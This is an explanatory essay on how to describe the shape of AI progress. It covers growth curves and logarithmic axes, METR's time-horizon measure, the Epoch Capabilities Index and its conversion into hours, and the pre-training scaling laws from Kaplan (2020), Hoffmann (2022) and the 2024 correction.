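# What it means for AI progress to flatten: compute, time, capability, and how to state the claim

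## Growth curves, logarithmic axes and what "flattening" can mean

Some forecasters describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as exponential, some as linear, and others as flattening or soon to flatten. Estimates of when AI systems will match human workers depend a good deal on who is right. But each of these words describes the shape of a curve, and that shape depends on what each axis measures and how it is scaled.

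The same results can correctly be called linear, flattening or exponential, depending on which quantities are compared. In an invented example, a laboratory builds one model a year and uses ten times as much computation each time: 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. The models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points on a test. One analyst plots the score against the year and calls progress linear, at ten points a year. Another plots the score against computation and calls progress flattening, because the first ten-point gain took 9 extra units and the last took 9,000. A third finds that the length of the tasks a model can finish doubles with every ten points, and calls progress exponential.

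### The curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. For modest rates, this is about 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. People judging exponential growth by eye tend to read it as linear and so underestimate it. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a study of how people read graphs, calls this error the exponential growth bias.

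| Growth | Formula | Example | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | plain axes |
| Exponential | y = a · rᵗ | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | log y |
| Hyperbolic | y = a / (T − t) | 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 | none of the four plots |
| Power law | y = a · xᵏ | x: 1, 4, 16, 64, 256; y: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | log-log |
| Logarithmic | y = a + b · log₁₀ x | x: 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000; y: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | log x |
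| S-shaped (logistic) | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | 3.6, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 96.4 | none of the four plots |

In the formulas, t is time, x is an input such as computation, and the other letters are constants. "Log y" means that only the vertical axis is logarithmic, "log x" means that only the horizontal axis is, and "log-log" means that both are.

Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage growth rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The hyperbolic row grows by 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. Its formula divides by the time left until a date T (here T = 6), so the value becomes infinite at T. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a process that has followed a hyperbola must stop following it before T. The double exponential series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, in which each value is the square of the one before, also grows faster than exponentially,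 but it stays finite at every date.

Power laws and logarithmic curves usually relate an output to an input rather than to time. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, which depends on the exponent k. With k = ½, as in the table, four times the input gives twice the output. An exponent between 0 and 1 means diminishing returns (each further unit of input adds less than the unit before), an exponent above 1 means increasing returns, and a negative exponent describes a quantity that falls as the input grows. A logarithmic curve eventually grows more slowly than any power law with a positive exponent, because multiplying the input by a fixed factor only adds a fixed amount to the output.

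The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. L is its ceiling, 100 in the table, and m is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling. The example grows almost exponentially at first, multiplying by 2.8 and then by 2.5. It gains 25 points in the interval before the midpoint and 25 in the interval after, then 15, then 6.4. The midpoint is the inflection point, where the slope stops rising and begins to fall. The percentage growth rate falls throughout, but the early decline is so small that it may not be visible in noisy data, which makes it hard to fit an S-curve to an unfinished trend.

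### Reading a logarithmic axis

Equal distances on a linear axis represent equal differences, such as 0 to 2,500 and 2,500 to 5,000, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications, such as 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. When the vertical axis is logarithmic, the slope of a line therefore measures relative change, as *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* explains.

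The invented laboratory's scores look quite different on the four kinds of plot when computation is on the horizontal axis:

- **Plain axes.** If the horizontal axis is 10 centimetres wide, the first three results sit within the first millimetre and the fourth at one centimetre. The curve shoots up to 40 points and then takes nine centimetres to gain ten more.
- **Log y.** The results stay just as crowded on the left, and the bend gets sharper. The rise from 10 to 20 takes up a full doubling's worth of height, the rise from 40 to 50 about a third of that.
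- **Log x.** The five results spread out evenly and each stands ten points above its neighbour. They form a straight line.
- **Log-log.** The spacing is even again, but the line bends downward, because the score multiplies by 2, then 1.5, then 1.33, then 1.25. A power law would have kept that factor constant.

A straight line means nearly opposite things on the two mixed plots. On log y it shows constant percentage growth, and the same data would curve upward on plain axes. On log x it shows diminishing returns, because each equal gain takes ten times as much input as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) is mainly about this contrast, and argues that the straight line understates progress on a log-y chart and overstates it on a log-x chart. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes the relation from the other direction, saying that a developer needs exponentially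 more computation to raise accuracy by equal steps. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but whether such returns are disappointing depends on what the points are worth. The step from 40 to 50 may matter far more to users than the step from 10 to 20.

The first analyst's straight line against the calendar has a simple cause. The laboratory multiplies its computation by ten every year, so a step of one year is also a step of one tenfold on the log-x plot, and the two plots have the same shape. In symbols, if computation is rᵗ, a logarithmic return gives

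y = a + b · log₁₀(rᵗ) = a + (b · log₁₀ r) · t,

which is a linear function of time. If the laboratory could only double its computation each year, the score would rise by 3 points a year and not 10, with no change in what computation buys. Had the returns followed a power law instead, the same substitution would give (rᵗ)ᵏ = (rᵏ)ᵗ, an exponential in time. With k = ½ and computation growing fourfold a year, output doubles every year. Diminishing returns to an input can therefore coexist with exponential growth over time, as long as the input keeps growing exponentially.

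People often misread logarithmic axes. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths. Half the participants saw a linear vertical axis and half saw a logarithmic one. The researchers asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had increased more. Their regression results imply that about 84% of the linear-axis group answered correctly, against about 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also predicted the total a week ahead less accurately, guessing too high.

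The comprehension question favoured the plain axis because it was about an addition, and a logarithmic axis displays multiplications. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an advantage for the logarithmic axis in a different task. When a series grew exponentially, at rates around 31%, the logarithmic axis helped participants anticipate where it was going, since they only had to extend a straight line. The two axes are equally honest, but a plain axis is better for seeing how much a quantity has gained, and a logarithmic y-axis is better for seeing whether its growth rate has held.

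### Three meanings of flattening

"Flattening" can refer to the growth rate, the yearly gain or the level. The invented series below all begin with a 50% rise.

| What flattens | Level, years 0 to 4 | Yearly gain | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate only | 100, 150, 210, 280, 360 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50%, 40%, 33%, 29% |
| Yearly gain | 100, 150, 190, 220, 240 | 50, 40, 30, 20 | 50%, 27%, 16%, 9% |
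| Level (a plateau) | 100, 150, 190, 190, 190 | 50, 40, 0, 0 | 50%, 27%, 0%, 0% |

In the top row, exponential growth has ended, but each year's improvement is still bigger than the last, so someone who feels the yearly gains would say that progress is speeding up. The line bends downward on a log-y plot and upward on plain axes. In the middle row, the gains shrink, so the line bends downward on plain axes too, but the quantity keeps rising. The line is flat only in the bottom row, where it is flat on both plots.

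When a rising quantity reaches a plateau, its yearly gain has fallen to zero, and when a growing quantity's yearly gain shrinks, its growth rate falls. The reverse doesn't follow in either case. The growth rate can fall without the gains shrinking, and the gains can shrink every year without the quantity ever reaching a plateau. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, halving the gain each year. It will never pass 200. Now suppose the gains are instead 50 divided by 1, by 2, by 3, by 4 and so on. That quantity has no upper limit, although it grows slowly and reaches only about 359 after a hundred years. The two series share their first three values (100, 150, 175) and differ only slightly at the fourth (187.5 and 191.7). A few years of shrinking gains are therefore poor evidence of whether a curve will level off, or where.

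World population has gone through two of these changes but not yet the third. Its growth rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*. Exponential growth needs a constant rate, so population is not growing exponentially, as Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) states. The yearly addition kept rising until 1990, when it peaked at about 93.7 million people, according to Statistics Times' *World population*, a secondary compilation that projects about 69 million for 2026. The total is still rising, and the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that it will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, up from 8.2 billion in 2024.

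So the growth rate peaked more than 120 years before the population is projected to peak. In 1975, when four billion people were alive, a demographer could have correctly said that growth was no longer exponential. Yet instead of leveling off soon after, the population doubled to eight billion by 2022. Growth was close to linear for much of that time. Our World in Data dates the fifth, sixth, seventh and eighth billions to 1987, 1998, 2010 and 2022, eleven or twelve years apart.

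### Compute, efficiency and loss

In AI, the input on the horizontal axis is often computation, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the trained model. A developer can increase it without more training, for instance by letting the model work longer on each question.

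Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this by asking how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach a fixed level of capability. The name is a little narrow, because better training data counts towards the gain as well as better algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

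effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If a developer uses four times as much training compute as before, and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses "physical FLOP" for the operations actually carried out and "effective FLOP" for the figure adjusted for efficiency. A curve can flatten when plotted against one of these measures but not the other.

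On a log-x plot, a threefold efficiency gain moves the whole curve to the left by a fixed distance. For the invented laboratory, that would be a one-time gain of about 4.8 points at any given amount of compute. A steeper line helps more, because its advantage grows with every further multiplication of compute. Forethought gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. It halves the exponent in the computation needed to search ahead, and so doubles the slope on a log-x chart. If an innovation changes the slope, the efficiency gain differs between small and large models, and Epoch AI cautions that the usual picture of parallel lines is then an oversimplification. A single multiplier for effective compute then holds only near the scale at which it was measured.

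The vertical axis may show a test score, a length of task (the time horizon), a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or loss. Loss is a model's average error in predicting text, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. Lower loss is better, so a loss curve flattens as it falls. Some of the error is irreducible and would remain even with unlimited compute, because the preceding words don't fully determine the next one. Suppose the irreducible part is 2 and the reducible part halves with each tenfold increase in compute, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5. The reducible part alone follows a power law, so it makes a straight line on a log-log plot. The total falls from 6 to 4 to 3 to 2.5, and its line levels off towards 2 even though the power law has not changed.

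## How the unit of capability decides the shape of the curve

The third analyst of the invented laboratory called progress exponential because task length doubled with every ten points of test score. Real forecasters use both measures. One well-known chart shows the length of task that AI models can complete growing exponentially. Another shows a composite index of test scores rising in a nearly straight line, though the two charts cover many of the same models over the same years. Unlike distance or temperature, capability has no agreed unit, so whoever draws the chart has to choose a measure, and that choice partly determines the shape of the curve.

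### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by how long tasks take people. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. No existing test covered that whole range, so METR combined three sets of tasks. Human completion time put them on a common scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

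METR times skilled professionals as they do each task, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, so the rest rely on estimates.

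Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the curve that METR fits to the results, which comes to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each model. The curve is again logistic, but it falls, and its horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length. When t equals h the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the success rate drops as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and β at 1, the formula gives 50% on four-hour tasks, 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

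The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). That is a quarter of h when β is 1 and a sixteenth when β is ½. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR reports a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

Because two numbers describe the whole curve, the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements. METR showed this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This change nearly doubled the 80% horizon but lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks.

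METR corrected a related error on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized large values of β (a form of regularization, which is commonly used to keep estimates from becoming extreme), making every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The correction lowered the latest points most, so the trend became slightly less steep but remained exponential.

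Other choices can change the estimates more. METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. It considers task selection an even bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human timings. It solves a different problem, which is that benchmarks saturate within a few years and few models have taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat the capability C of each model and the difficulty D of each benchmark as unknowns and estimate them together:

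score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, and a high α means a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. With α at 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 95% at three.

Models that took more than one test make it possible to place the tests on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and the easy one has difficulty 0. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 88%, which puts it at 2. Model B scores 95% on the easy test, which puts it at 3, and 27% on the hard one, so the hard test must lie one unit above B, at 4. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it at 5. C is therefore three units ahead of A, although they have no test in common. In practice the slopes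 are also unknown and no set of values fits every score exactly, so a computer searches for the values that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones overall. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using no information about dates or compute.

The scores determine neither the scale's zero nor the size of its unit. For instance, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

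The zero of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is arbitrary, so percentage changes in it are meaningless. A gain of 15 points over GPT-5's score is 10% on the published scale, but the same gain is roughly 20% on the original scale. The ECI can flatten in the sense that its yearly gains shrink or its level stops rising, but a fall in its percentage growth rate would reflect only where Epoch AI put the zero.

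### Converting points into hours

The two formulas have the same structure. METR's success rate depends on log h minus log t, and the benchmark score depends on C minus D. So capability in the second formula should move with the logarithm of the time horizon, and it does. Using models that have both measures, Ho and colleagues fitted

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188 units.

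Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) that the equivalent rule of thumb for the published index is about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year. The starting values below are invented.

| Month | ECI | 80% time horizon | Gain in points | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour | | |
| 4 | 155 | 2 hours | 5 | 1 |
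| 8 | 160 | 4 hours | 5 | 2 |
| 12 | 165 | 8 hours | 5 | 4 |

One history is thus a straight line in ECI points and an exponential with a four-month doubling time in hours.

The rule is consistent with Epoch AI's own material. In its description of the index, Epoch AI writes that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched, but it doesn't give the success rate. As a second check, under the fitted formula, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.68 or 0.84 of the original units, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One doubling then takes 5.5 or 4.5 points, so 15 points a year imply a doubling time of 4.4 or 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues give inconsistent doubling times for their own trend, about five months in the main text and about four in a footnote calculation.

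But the rule describes an average over many models, and single releases can depart from it. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, the 50% horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, or 1.3 doublings. The 80% horizon rose by about 40%, or half a doubling. Under the rule, the same upgrade would be worth 6.5 points at the 50% success rate and 2.5 points at the 80% rate.

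The two measures also differ on when progress sped up in 2024 and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April of that year, and growth in the time horizon became 40% faster in October. If the conversion between them were exact, the index and the logarithm of the horizon would have accelerated by the same percentage on the same date.

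The conversion also changes what counts as flattening. If the ECI slowed from 15 points a year to 10, its line would bend, yet the horizon would still grow exponentially, doubling every six months. If the horizon instead grew by two hours a year, from 2 hours to 10, the ECI would gain 5 points in the first year, then 2.9, 2.1 and 1.6, so progress that is constant in hours would appear to slow on the index.

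### The argument from change of scale

One might ask which of the two charts shows the real shape of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* answers that neither does, since they are essentially one picture with a transformed vertical axis. The argument has five premises:

1. Test results can show that one model is more capable than another.
2. Any change of scale that keeps higher values higher also keeps this ranking.
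3. Such a change can alter the distances between models, and with them the shape of the curve. Scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 can become 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 without any model changing places.
4. The results give no reason to treat one of these scales as the true scale of capability.
5. "Exponential" means equal percentage gains, and percentages need a unit with equal steps and a zero that means "none".

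"Capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a unit that means something by itself, such as hours, dollars or errors per thousand tasks. The scale also needs a true zero for doubling to make sense. Degrees Celsius have equal steps, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is a convention. Kelvin has a true zero, so a temperature in kelvin can double.

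A claim that progress has accelerated requires only a scale with equal steps. METR reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Moving the scale's zero would not change that ratio, but the comparison assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

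Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The index is fitted to the sizes of the scores, not just their ranking. But the fit converts those sizes into distances by assuming a logistic curve, on which raising a score from 73% to 88% takes as much capability as raising it from 88% to 95%.

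The essay concedes that other plausible curves would leave the broad picture much the same. Its stronger objection is to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

This could matter for the apparent acceleration of 2024. Developers introduced many new reasoning benchmarks from that year on, just as reasoning models appeared, and these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite has a similar transition, from tasks that take seconds to longer ones. So both measures may have become more sensitive at about the time progress seemed to accelerate. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, but it is a reason not to treat the accelerations on the two measures as independent confirmation of each other.

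Choosing a meaningful unit does not always settle the shape either, because the same results can have several. Five invented models attempt the same large set of tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 20 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 40 |
| 5 | 98.75% | 1.25% | 80 |

Gains in tasks solved shrink from 10 points to 1.25, so that column flattens. Attempts per failure double each time, so that column grows exponentially. All three columns have a true zero and a plain meaning. Someone who checks every answer may care most about the first column, while someone who wants to leave the system unattended may care most about the last. Readers can check a claim of exponential growth once the unit is named, but they still have to decide whether that unit matters for their purpose.

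### Human time as a unit

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that it already has the kind of unit the argument requires. Two hours of work is twice as much as one, and employers pay for labour by the hour. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is sceptical of reading anything into the shape of most benchmark curves, but it makes an exception for metrics that estimate real-world quantities, including time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, and studies of how much faster people work with AI.

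The timings are also measured independently of the models, so METR could have found that success had little to do with task length, which would have made the horizon useless. Single timings are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of them lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length. But task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, and METR (2026) argues that errors of this size would hardly affect the long-run doubling time. Systematic errors on the longest tasks are more worrying, because they could distort estimates of recent acceleration.

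The usual objection is that task length stands in for other kinds of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the exercise the product of a flawed premise and criticises using human completion time to measure difficulty. METR itself calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. When it applied its method to visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models are poor at visual perception. How hard an hour of human work is for a model therefore depends on the field, so a horizon in hours only makes sense together with the kind of work it covers.

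Task length may stand in for the number of steps at which a model can go wrong. If a model fails 2% of steps and can't recover from a failure, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. If it fails 1% of steps, it has the same chance at about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. On this account, exponential growth in the time horizon reflects an exponential fall in the error rate per step, which is again a quantity with a natural unit.

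*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* offers a different explanation, that the exponential comes from the people METR timed. Each equal step in difficulty may multiply the time humans need by the same factor. If so, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. In support, the essay points out that people's completion times tend to differ by multiples. For example, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's code. The figures fit both explanations, so we can't tell from them whether ability is "really" exponential or linear.

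The choice of testers affects the trend less than it affects the horizons themselves. If everyone METR timed had been ten times faster, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would change only if the difference in speed varied with task length.

The essay also gives a counterexample to equating the time horizon with capability. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to accept if capability has its everyday meaning. The increase in minutes is unremarkable, since any quantity that more than doubles gains more in that step than in its whole previous history, so the example doesn't challenge the horizon measurement itself. METR similarly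 warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may take more human work to fix.

Measuring capability in money would avoid some of these difficulties, and the essay describes it as the least bad measure. But the amount customers will pay for an upgrade reflects its value to them, which can be large even when the improvement is small.

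### Two claims about exponential progress

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's 80% horizon and a doubling time of about seven months. It concludes that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year" and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct for task length, which grows by a factor of 3.3 in one year and about 1,250 in six years if it doubles every seven months.

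O'Neill and colleagues' mistake is to replace "task length" with "capable". On the five-point rule, the same trend adds between 8 and 9 ECI points a year and about 51 points in six years, or two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The data don't make "1,000 times" a better description of that improvement than "51 points". They can still say that the length of software task, in human time, that models complete with 80% success has more than tripled each year. They add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks, but that caveat is about the range of tasks and doesn't justify treating task length as a measure of capability.

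*Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes the opposite claim. It criticises Ethan Mollick, a management professor who fitted exponential curves to four benchmarks scored in percentages. The essay is right that these scores can't keep growing exponentially, because the curves would soon pass 100%. On GDPval, which compares AI output with that of human professionals, the fitted curve stood at 87% in early March 2026 and would have reached 100% about seven weeks later.

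It then takes the four charts as evidence that AI itself is improving along a slowing, logistic curve. This is the same kind of mistake that O'Neill and colleagues make, because the ceiling is a property of the test. Under the ECI's formula, a model series that gains one unit of capability per release would score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark in the middle of the series' range. The scores form an S-curve even though capability rises linearly. If the conversion to hours holds, the time horizon grows exponentially throughout.

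The essay anticipates part of this reply, arguing that a metric is either meaningful, including its ceiling, or not worth plotting. But a test can rank models well in the middle of its range and still give little information about models near the top.

Its brief dismissal of METR's chart also misreads the horizon, which measures how long a task would take a human. It suggests that longer horizons might only mean that developers let AI systems run for longer, but models usually finish much sooner than people do. A stronger objection is that extra computation can raise success rates on tasks of any length. On the puzzle benchmark among Mollick's four, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27 and scored notably lower. A chart of scores against release dates doesn't show how much of a gain came from a better model and how much from spending more on each answer.

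## Performance against compute

A chart of performance against compute can show whether a gain came from a better model or from more compute, because training compute and inference compute each get their own axis. The best-studied curve of this kind is for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Researchers call the formulas they fit to this curve scaling laws. Much of the pessimism about returns to compute comes from an exponent published in 2020, but a formula from 2022 gives a very different estimate of how much compute the same kind of progress requires.

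### The pre-training formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. When the model's size suited the budget and text was plentiful, loss followed a power law in training compute C, with C₀ as a constant:

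L = (C₀ / C)^0.05.

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers this loss by about 11%. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from it at the upper end of their data, but wrote that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that includes the irreducible part. They had trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

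L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

- **L** is the loss at the end of training.
- **E** is the irreducible loss.
- **N** is the number of parameters, and A / N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a finite model.
- **D** is the number of training tokens, and B / D^b is the extra loss that comes from having finite text.
- **A, B, a and b** are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

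Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer has to trade a larger model against more text. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the solution. The best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting these into the formula makes both extra losses shrink at the same rate, which leaves

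L = E + K / C^k, where k = ab / (a + b).

K is another constant. The reducible loss, K / C^k, follows a power law, and k measures how fast it falls.

The 2022 constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered data on 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph, then repeated the fit. The published value of b, 0.28, was rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the loss from finite text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

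Early stopping matters because the fit is a search, and a search that ends early stays close to its initial guess. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts a search from each of 4,500 points on a grid of guesses for the five constants and keeps the best result. Early stopping explained two oddities in the 2022 paper. The paper's margin of error for one exponent was so narrow that achieving it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Its constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test their findings. The corrected constants imply about 20.

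### The price of halving the error

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative uses the 2020 exponent to calculate how much more compute a lower loss requires. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. He notes that computer scientists would rarely consider a problem tractable if it scaled that badly.

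A graph in the 2020 paper shows the error halving from 6 to 3 as compute increases a millionfold. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and that another halving after that would probably be "game over".

The arithmetic is right for a formula without a floor. With a floor, total loss eventually reaches a point where no amount of compute can halve it. Under the corrected constants, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. The remaining 0.16 is the model's distance from the lowest possible loss, and halving it takes 2^(1/k) times the compute.

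| Constants | E | a | b | k | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.817 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.178 | 49 times |

The corrected figure of 49 is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give standard errors of about 0.02 for both exponents. Raising both by that much changes the figure to 40, and lowering both changes it to 62.

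So halving the reducible loss takes dozens of times as much compute, rather than a million times as much. Ord's argument still holds in a weaker form, because an investor who has to spend 50 times as much to halve the reducible loss faces steep diminishing returns. The exponents in the two formulas also measure different things, and a small exponent for total loss is compatible with a larger one for reducible loss. With the corrected constants, reducible loss is 29% of the total at 10²⁰ FLOP, so total loss there falls as if its exponent were 0.29 × 0.178, or about 0.05. This matches the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found, but they used different text and mostly much smaller training runs, so the match may be a coincidence.

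The percentage drop in total loss is a poor guide to what users notice. Ord gives the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase of about 70 times at each step. He agrees that each step brought a very perceptible leap. If these models had followed the corrected formula with the best split between parameters and text, each step would have cut reducible loss by a little over half, but total loss by only 9% and then 5%.

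### Built-in bends and real departures

Ord thinks the 2022 results make things worse. On log-log axes, the curve of loss against compute in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper isn't quite straight, so it is not a power law, and he concludes that better quality takes more compute than a power law would predict. For total loss that is true. But a constant E produces exactly this bend, even if the reducible part follows a perfect power law, as the corrected formula shows:

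| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss | Total loss, 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.11 | 2.93 | | 2.92 |
| 10²¹ | 0.49 | 2.31 | 21% | 2.30 |
| 10²³ | 0.21 | 2.03 | 12% | 1.99 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.09 | 1.91 | 6% | 1.84 |

Reducible loss falls by 56% at every step, so only the line for total loss bends. This flattening follows from the formula, so a developer who observes it learns nothing new about scaling.

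It would be news if a large training run departed from the law, ending with a higher loss than the formula predicts for its number of parameters and tokens. Researchers need a good estimate of E to detect such a departure, as the last column shows. The original and corrected constants give nearly the same losses at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, within the range of the training runs used for the fits, but at 10²⁵ FLOP the losses differ by 0.07. If a run of that size ended at a loss of 1.91, it would be on trend under the corrected constants, but a researcher using the 2022 constants would find the reducible loss about 50% higher than predicted and might announce that scaling had stalled.

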